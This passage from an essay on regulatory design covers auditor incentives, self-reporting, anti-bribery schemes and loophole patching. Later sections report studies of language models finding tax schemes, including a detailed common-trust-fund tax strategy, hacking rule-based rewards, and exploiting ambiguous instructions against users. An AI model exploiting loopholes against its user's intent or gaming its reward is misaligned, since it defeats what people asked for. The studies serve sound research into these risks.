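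Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample contained 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half stayed under the old system, and the other half faced four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
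- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent of all plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. The auditors' false reporting had made the plants appear to cluster just below the limit.

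Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced such readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

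Most of the gap between auditors' and engineers' readings under the old system must have come from false reports. Plants knew when their auditor was coming, so some may have cleaned up for the day, as American counties did when they knew the monitors would be running. An auditor's honest reading could then be lower than the engineers' later one. But plants under the new system also knew the dates and had more reason to clean up, and the gap there was small.

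About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings. But those plants had long records of violations, so the extreme readings were probably real.

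The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Better reports changed plants' conduct only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent.

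The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but its timing was not randomised. The changes also support one another. A higher fee does little good if plants still choose their auditors, because an auditor can hand the extra money back to win business, and randomly assigned auditors still need a fee that covers the cost of taking the readings.

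A plant can still bribe its assigned auditor, although the auditor now risks a re-check. Auditors can also bribe the engineers, and Duflo and colleagues warn that such arrangements might develop over longer than the two years they studied. The bonus also has a weakness. It depends on rank, so if every auditor understated pollution by the same amount, their average pay would stay at 45,000 rupees.

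Each year, about 30 percent of plants under the new system submitted no audit, some because they considered themselves exempt, even though the official penalty was closure. Duflo and colleagues still tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They also noted that rotating auditors every year might work less well for financial accounts, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

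### Letting offenders report themselves

A regulator can also get information from offenders by charging them less for breaches they report themselves. If it catches one offender in ten and fines each one $1,000, a breach costs an offender $100 on average. Charging $100 to anyone who confesses keeps deterrence the same, and a cautious offender would rather pay that than risk the full fine. The regulator can then do fewer inspections. If 200 out of 1,000 firms confess, it needs 80 inspections instead of 100 to check one in ten of the others. Cutting the charge to $50 would make confession more attractive, but it would also halve the cost of breaking the rule.

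Firms may exploit the discount by confessing to a minor breach to hide a serious one. If the regulator never inspects firms that have confessed, a factory hiding a breach that carries a $5,000 fine can confess to a minor one, pay $100, and avoid an inspection that would have cost it $500 on average. The regulator must therefore still inspect some of the firms that confess. But if confessing puts a firm on a list for much heavier inspection, as a violation does in Harrington's scheme, fewer firms will confess.

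People who use loopholes rarely think they have anything to confess. American tax law deals with this by setting a lower penalty for schemes that taxpayers disclose, which rewards them for revealing the facts whether or not they accept that they owe more tax.

### Paying officials to be strict

An official who decides whether a firm has complied can sell his decision. The government could pay him extra for each permit he refuses, but he would then gain by refusing firms that deserve one. Angelucci and Russo (2017) analyse this problem and propose a solution in *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports*.

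In their model, an entrepreneur wants a permit worth G to her, and an official checks whether she has complied with a regulation. Both of them know the result, but the government sees only his decision. Let R be the bonus he gets for refusing a permit, and pF the penalty he can expect for taking a bribe or making a dishonest decision. An applicant who failed the check will pay up to G for the permit, so he turns her down only if

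R ≥ G − pF.

He can also threaten to refuse an applicant who passed unless she pays him. She can safely ignore him only if carrying out the threat would not benefit him, which requires

R ≤ pF.

No bonus can prevent both bribery and extortion unless the expected penalty, pF, is at least half the value of the permit, G. If the permit is worth $1,000 and the expected penalty is $200, the government's bonus must be at least $800 to prevent bribery and at most $200 to prevent extortion.

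With the $800 bonus, officials could demand the permit's full value from people who had complied, so in the model nobody would apply. The government does better to pay a flat salary and tolerate bribery, because bribes at least make breaking the rule expensive. If officials detect 60 percent of violators, an applicant who doesn't comply expects to pay $600 in bribes, so she complies if complying costs her less. But everyone who doesn't comply still gets a permit.

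Angelucci and Russo's solution is to let the applicant report to the government, perhaps by text message, after the check but before the official decides. If she reports that she failed, the government automatically refuses the permit and pays the official $800. If she doesn't report anything, the official decides, and he gets the same pay whether he grants the permit or refuses it.

An applicant who passed therefore stays silent. The official gains nothing by refusing her and would risk the $200 penalty, so she can ignore his threats. An applicant who failed can't get the permit without a bribe, so she loses nothing by confessing, and the government can offer her a small refund to make it worthwhile. A $1,000 bribe would leave the official with $800 after the expected penalty, no more than he gets from her confession. The government never has to check her claim.

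The official must not be able to commit himself to a refusal before the applicant reports, because an applicant who had passed might then as well confess too. The government must also prevent an applicant who failed from selling the official a promise of silence, for example by accepting reports only some time after their meeting.

The official might ask an applicant who passed to confess falsely and share the bonus. After the expected penalty, he could offer her only $600 for a permit worth $1,000, so she would refuse. He would do better to recruit people who never wanted a permit. Angelucci and Russo suggest assigning applicants to officials at random and limiting how many each official can handle. With 20 officials, a fake applicant has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the one who recruited her. Her confession is then worth only $40 to him on average, so a $50 application fee makes the fraud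 unprofitable. But if all 20 officials share the proceeds, every fake applicant brings the group $800.

The bonuses also cost public money. If each dollar the government pays out costs society $1.50, the scheme is better than tolerating bribery only when each wrongly granted permit does more than $1,200 of harm.

Angelucci and Russo present a theoretical model, not a trial, but they point to similar arrangements already in use. Some British local authorities pay private parking enforcers a bonus for uncontested tickets, and drivers who pay early often get a discount. The scheme assumes that the applicant and the official agree on whether she passed, as they would after weighing a truck. If they disagree about what the rule means, she may believe she passed and refuse to confess. The official then gets no bonus and can again earn more than his salary only by taking a bribe.

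## How loopholes are found, copied and closed

Even an honest inspector can only check whether people followed a rule's wording. If the wording has a gap, somebody still has to notice and repair it, and the repair may not last. Jehiel and Newman built their model to explain why employers and legislators keep repeating others' mistakes.

### Why people relax rules that work

In the model, an employer hires a worker to do useful work but doesn't know whether he can also put effort into something that benefits only himself, which Jehiel and Newman call cheating. One unit of work would make a project certain to succeed, and 0.4 units give it a 40 percent chance. A success is worth 0.8 to her, and she can pay him only for success. Each extra bit of effort tires him more than the last, and the number of units of work he does equals his pay for a success. If he can cheat, each unit of effort he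 spends on it is worth 0.5 to him.

She has two sensible contracts to choose from. The cheap one pays 0.4 for a success. A worker who can't cheat then does 0.4 units of work, and she earns 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.16 on average. A worker who can cheat gets more from cheating than from working, so he does no work and she earns nothing. The tight contract pays 0.5, which is just enough to keep him working in either case, and it earns her 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. (Jehiel and Newman also let her ban the cheating and pay to monitor it, but this example leaves that option out.)

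If μ is the probability she gives to cheating being impossible, she chooses the cheap contract when

0.16μ > 0.15,

which means when she is more than about 94 percent sure.

Before hiring anyone, each new employer watches one worker at another firm. She can tell whether he cheats, but she can't see his contract. If he cheats, she learns that cheating is possible and offers the tight contract. If he doesn't, either cheating is impossible or his contract deterred him, so she becomes somewhat more confident that it is impossible.

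Suppose cheating is possible, half of existing employers use the cheap contract, and every new employer starts out 90 percent sure that cheating is impossible. A new employer who sees an honest worker becomes about 95 percent sure (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)). She offers the cheap contract, and her worker cheats. The other half of new employers see cheating and offer the tight contract. A rule that deters all cheating also hides the fact that cheating is possible, so their honest workers falsely reassure the next new employers. At any time, half of employers have a contract with the loophole, even though they all reasoned correctly.

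The loophole becomes less common as newcomers watch more workers, but the decline is slow. If each newcomer watches k workers, the share of employers with the loophole, x, settles where x = (1 − x)ᵏ, which is 38 percent for two workers and still about 16 percent for ten. When employers start out confident and watch only current workers, the whole population can swing between tight and cheap contracts. When everyone uses tight contracts, newcomers see no cheating and all choose cheap ones. The next newcomers see cheating everywhere and return to tight ones. These swings die out if employers also look at earlier periods.

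The opposite mistake can last even longer. If everyone uses the tight contract, nobody finds out whether cheating is possible, and if it isn't, they all overpay indefinitely. With the starting belief of 90 percent, employers who all use the tight contract always earn 0.15 each. If instead half fall victim whenever cheating is possible, employers earn an average of 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.152. Loopholes leave employers slightly better off overall because the others learn from the victims' losses.

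Letting newcomers read old contracts would help only if they could tell why each term was there. Jehiel and Newman give the example of a rule against gathering in the coffee room, which may be meant to stop idle chat or to protect people from asbestos in the ceiling. They note that a public record of past cheating would be valuable but probably expensive to maintain. It would cost less to add a note beside each provision naming the exploit it blocks, so that anyone who wants to delete it knows what that could allow.

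Jehiel and Newman offer anecdotes rather than data, and their explanation fits companies better than legislatures, which keep a record in statutes, debates and court rulings. It suggests that a company should be careful when hiring a manager from a successful rival. If the rival had good rules, the manager may never have seen anyone cheat. People promoted from within, or even hired from a firm that failed, know what can go wrong.

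Closing one loophole can also reveal another. In a version of the model with two ways to cheat, an employer who blocks the worker's preferred method may learn about the other only when the worker switches to it. Contracts grow longer as employers add clauses, until an employer who has seen no cheating goes back to a short contract.

### Sharing the cost of a search

Jehiel and Newman's workers mostly know at once how to cheat. Real agents often have to search for a loophole, and the search can cost more than any one of them would gain. Suppose it costs $300 to find a scheme that saves each user $100. A single user would lose $200 by searching for it. Three would break even, and four who split the cost would pay $75 each and come out $25 ahead. In the earlier notation, a search that is certain to succeed is worthwhile for n users when

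n(G − K − pF) > S.

J. Crew's advisers needed only one client because $250 million was at stake. When a loophole saves each user little, whoever pays to find it has to sell it to many clients. If an adviser spends $300 finding a scheme that saves each client $100, and charges $40 for it, he needs eight clients to cover his costs. If he gains one client a month and the government takes three years to close the loophole, he collects $1,440 and makes a profit of $1,140.

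The adviser has to worry about copying too, since a rival who learns the scheme can sell it without having paid to find it. He therefore has a reason to keep it secret, which also hides it from the tax authority. But a scheme becomes harder to hide as it spreads. In September, *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026) reported a sign that American authorities were preparing to act against a strategy for cutting tax on ordinary income that the investment firm AQR had popularised among wealthy people.

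Expert searches are expensive. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, note that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. They needed at least nine hours of expert time for each of 36 known schemes to turn public descriptions into complete steps and check them. At that rate, just reconstructing a scheme that the authorities already know about costs $9,000 or more. If software cut the cost of the search in the example from $300 to $30, a single user with $100 to save could pay for it, and many buyers would no longer have to share the cost of finding a small loophole.

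### Searching with language models

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do this work. For each of the 36 schemes, they gave OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the relevant law and a taxpayer's starting position and goal, then asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's strategies and 7 of Claude's would work.

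One of o1-preview's strategies appears to have been new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several people's money, and two offsetting bets, so that one gains what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 80 percent of the fund, and one bet loses $100,000 while the other gains $100,000. The fund closes the losing bet first, and $80,000 of the loss is his. The other members then put in more money until his share is 20 percent. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and $20,000 of the gain is his. He reports a net loss of $60,000, although the fund has lost nothing. Closing both bets in the same year avoids the restrictions that Congress placed on offsetting bets.

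The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that it could not work, then asked the models whether it was still potentially viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken schemes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepted 31. Checking ideas can therefore be expensive even when generating them is cheap. If checking each of o1-preview's strategies took nine hours at $1,000 an hour, the checking would cost about $29,000 for every strategy that worked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results probably understate what current ones can do.

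Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model on rules using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Their test set, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers made 32 of them by taking real rules on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets and removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are the same invented systems moved to fictional worlds.

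In each round, the model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans for getting a high score. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what each plan would achieve and scored it. Every successful exploit led to a patch in the next round's rules, and any plan that violated a patch scored zero.

The table shows the percentage of known patches for which each method found the matching loophole. All the methods could write the same number of plans.

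| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write many plans without training or patches | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Add patches each round, without training | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| Combine and vary the instructions, without training | 53 | 52 | 59 |
| Train the model, with patches | 61 | 52 | 52 |

Training did best on the real rules, but simpler methods matched or beat it on the other 40 systems. An agent could therefore find many of these loopholes just by asking an ordinary model for a large number of plans.

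The researchers took the real cases from news reports, forums and policy documents. The model may have read about these loopholes during its original training, which would make them easier to find than new ones. That can't explain its success in the fictional worlds, although those loopholes also follow well-known patterns. The matching also favoured broad plans. A single plan for cheap flights matched nine of ten amendments by recommending, among other things, tickets to a more distant city, carry-on luggage only and a comparison of fuel surcharges. Human annotators agreed with 93 of the 100 match judgements they checked, so careless scoring is unlikely to account for most of the result.

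Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first exploit but eventually found nearly as many as before. As in tax, larger penalties don't apply to a plan that stays within the wording of the rules.

### What patching does to a determined searcher

For five of the real systems, training continued past 10 rounds to 100. The model found 219 distinct loopholes, including 12 in the salary rules of the American basketball league and 65 in airline tickets. In most systems the highest score came early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Many patches banned only the visible form of an exploit, so later plans often kept the old exploit and reworded it to fit the patches. For example, an employer who banned tapping the "e" key over lunch would leave employees free to tap any other key.

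Liu and colleagues conclude that the cycle of searching for loopholes and patching them never stabilizes. Their figures also show that scores fell as patches accumulated, and in four of the five systems, no plan passed the checks in the final round. Patching therefore seems to have made exploits much less rewarding, even though it didn't stop the search. However, a rulebook with as many as 58 added patches might also have blocked many honest plans, which the study did not measure.

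Real rules can take decades to repair. When the maker of a branded drug sues a generic competitor over a patent, American law can delay approval of the generic for 30 months. Companies used to obtain several delays in a row, until Congress limited them in 2003 to one per generic application. Brand-name manufacturers could also pay competitors to settle lawsuits and stay out of the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that such deals could violate competition law. Bills to stop companies from moving patients to slightly altered versions of a drug were still before Congress in 2026. The trained model produced patches in much the same order, including one resembling the unpassed bills. Liu and colleagues warn that this was a tendency in one case and that the method does not guarantee it.

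### Whether models and firms use what they find

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models exploit ambiguous instructions. Each model was told to keep as many gold rings as possible but to comply with the user, who asked for "some" rings. Giving away one ring arguably satisfies that request. Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials like this, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series usually gave more. When asked, nearly all the models said the user wanted more than one, so those that gave only one had not simply misunderstood.

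The pattern changed in a second test, where the rule had the form "A and B or C" and the answer depended on which two conditions belonged together. In a card game with such a rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than Gemini 2.0 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the reading that earned it more points, though it was far from consistent. In a tax version, many models picked the reading with the lower tax. But several also said that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less, sometimes because they expected high rates to reduce revenue, so it is unclear whether they knowingly defeated the law's purpose. Choi and colleagues gave the models a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the results don't show how often models exploit ambiguity without such a goal.

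Models also break rules openly, which is evasion rather than loophole use. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, a 2026 paper on twelve models, describes more than 6,000 violations of regulations. In 96 percent of them, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule.

None of these studies documents a company that used AI to find a loophole and profited from it. The Norwegian tax authority has caught people using AI to forge documents for fictitious deductions, according to Digi.no's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel med kunstig intelligens*, but that is evasion too. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that companies aren't searching this way, since advisers keep their schemes secret and tax returns don't record who or what devised them. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2026) argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do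 because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them did.

### When the rules are written as code

Some governments want to publish rules in a form that computers can apply directly, and researchers are trying to automate the translation. *Law And Order* (2026), for example, deals with turning tax law into formal code. Machine-readable rules should reduce honest mistakes, but they may also make it easier to find out exactly what the rules allow.

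*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated 80 firms over 240 periods. Each firm chose among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learned which strategies were profitable by trial and error and by copying successful rivals. With vague rules, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the legal limit. With machine-readable rules, the share was 41.1%, and a measure of harm to consumers was 0.202, up from 0.175 with vague rules.

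The regulator's own data showed the share of firms near the limit rising from 0.281 to 0.403, which exaggerated the change. Precise rules made measurement more precise, so firms that had always been near the limit now showed up there. A regulator who sees more bunching after putting a rule into code should check whether firms have really moved closer to the limit.

In another version, the regulator changed the limit and the frequency of audits whenever it observed too much harm or clustering. Harm fell to 0.194, but the share of firms near the limit hardly changed, because firms moved with the limit. The regulator did better when it also randomised which firms it audited and reviewed firms that showed signs of harming consumers, even if they were within the limit. The table shows what happened without each of these safeguards.

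| Regulator's design | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome checks and random audits | 0.383 | 0.177 |
| Outcome checks only | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| Random audits only | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| Neither, but a third more audits | 0.408 | 0.196 |

The outcome checks accounted for most of the effect. They catch conduct that meets the limit but does harm, which an audit of compliance with the limit can't do, however the regulator picks its targets. Even so, about 80 percent of firms used some strategy near or beyond the edge of the law.

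Every number in the simulation is invented, including the costs and harm of each strategy, so it can show only that such effects are possible. Some of the result follows directly from the assumptions, because machine-readable rules in the simulation make the limit clearer and also let firms adjust faster and copy one another more. When He kept only the clearer measurement, the share near the limit was 0.376, not far above the figure for vague rules. The outcome checks need a reasonably good measure of harm. The paper suggests that a bad result should lead to a review, with reasons and a right of appeal, instead of an automatic penalty.

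### Closing gaps sooner

A designer can try to find loopholes before they spread, or shorten the time people have to profit from them. The table shows how some of these remedies affect the adviser who spends $300 on a search and gains one client a month. It assumes that searching a draft law has a 61 percent chance of finding the loophole first, the rate at which the trained model matched real patches. It also assumes that clients always pay the adviser 40 percent of what they expect to save.

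| Remedy | Average number of clients | Fee per client | Adviser's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the loophole lasts three years | 36 | $40 | $1,140 |
| The government searches the draft | 14 | $40 | $262 |
| The adviser must disclose the scheme, and the government closes it after six months | 6 | $40 | −$60 |
| The loophole lasts three years, but clients see a 70 percent chance of having to repay their savings | 36 | $12 | $132 |

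*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies red-teaming, the security practice of testing a system by attacking it, to the text of the European Union's AI Act. The Act came into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Complying can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Companies therefore have good reason to satisfy the Act's wording as cheaply as they can.

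Yew and her co-authors looked for ways to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. A company might add a person who passes on an AI system's advice and then argue that the system isn't autonomous. It might call commercial work scientific research, as Japan did when it killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company could therefore use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below this threshold but performs almost as well.

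These are predictions, and Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote. The predictions came too late to change the draft. Yew and colleagues suggest using technical standards and later amendments to say that the Act still covers systems with a human or conventional software on top, and having independent assessors judge risk instead of the companies themselves. Lawmakers could have settled the first point by adding a sentence before the Act passed.

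Experts have to throw out the false leads from a search of a draft, and the search will still miss some loopholes. If a draft has five loopholes and a search has a 61 percent chance of finding each one independently, the search finds all five only 8 percent of the time. If the designer doesn't act on the findings, publishing them can teach people what to exploit. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 tax schemes for this reason, but gave all 36 to the American tax authority.

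**Mandatory disclosure.** The United States requires taxpayers and advisers to report their part in "listed transactions", schemes that the tax authority has publicly identified as abusive. The list only helps against copies of known schemes, so American rules also require reports of deals with certain warning signs, such as an adviser who insists on confidentiality. In the example, disclosure makes the search unprofitable because the adviser can't sign up eight clients in six months. Disclosure wouldn't help if the government took another three years to act on the report.

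Disclosure takes up honest taxpayers' time, because the warning signs also appear in ordinary deals, and cautious advisers may overwhelm the authority with reports of harmless deals. The definition of a reportable scheme is itself a rule and has its own gaps. Imitators could also use the public list to find schemes, which is presumably why the American list leaves out the details needed to carry them out.

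**Rewards for reporting gaps.** Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and a government could do the same for loopholes. In the example, an adviser who has already found the scheme can make $1,440 by selling it, so only a larger reward would persuade him to report it. The government could still come out ahead, because his 36 clients would otherwise save $3,600 in tax. A law student with no clients would report it for much less. Rewards therefore work best on people who notice a loophole but can't easily use or sell it, unlike J. Crew's owners, whom no plausible reward would have tempted.

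Automated search makes rewards for reporting loopholes harder to run. If someone can generate 1,000 plausible reports in an afternoon and each takes an expert a day to check, the office won't be able to keep up. A small refundable fee would discourage careless reports. The government would also have to exclude the officials who draft the law, who could otherwise leave a gap and have a friend report it.

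**Fast and retroactive patches.** A patch that applies only to the future lets early users keep their gains. A retroactive patch takes those gains back, and the prospect of one makes a scheme less attractive, as the last row of the table shows. But it also hurts people who relied on the law in good faith, and courts may strike it down, as a court did with the Treasury's regulation against Liberty Global. A common compromise is to announce a change and make it effective from that day, even if the legislature votes on it months later. This prevents a rush to use the loophole before the vote and takes nothing from people who acted before the announcement.

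Rapid rule changes also burden everyone who has to keep up with them. In the simulation of machine-readable rules, a regulator that learned by trial and error reduced harm to 0.183, but its index of rule changes was about 13 times as high as under ordinary updates.

Suppose a new loophole appears every month, and each one costs the government $100,000 a month until it is closed. Suppose also that each update of the rules costs firms $2 million in total to read and apply, however many patches it contains.

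| Time between updates | Monthly cost of reading updates | Average monthly loss from open loopholes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Six months | $333,000 | $300,000 | $633,000 |
| One year | $167,000 | $600,000 | $767,000 |

Twice-yearly updates are the cheapest of the three. If cheaper searching made loopholes appear four times as fast, the best interval would fall from about six months to about three. A designer can also fix minor loopholes on a schedule and costly ones immediately. A loophole that costs $5 million a month justifies an immediate $2 million update, while one that costs $100,000 a month can wait for the next scheduled change.
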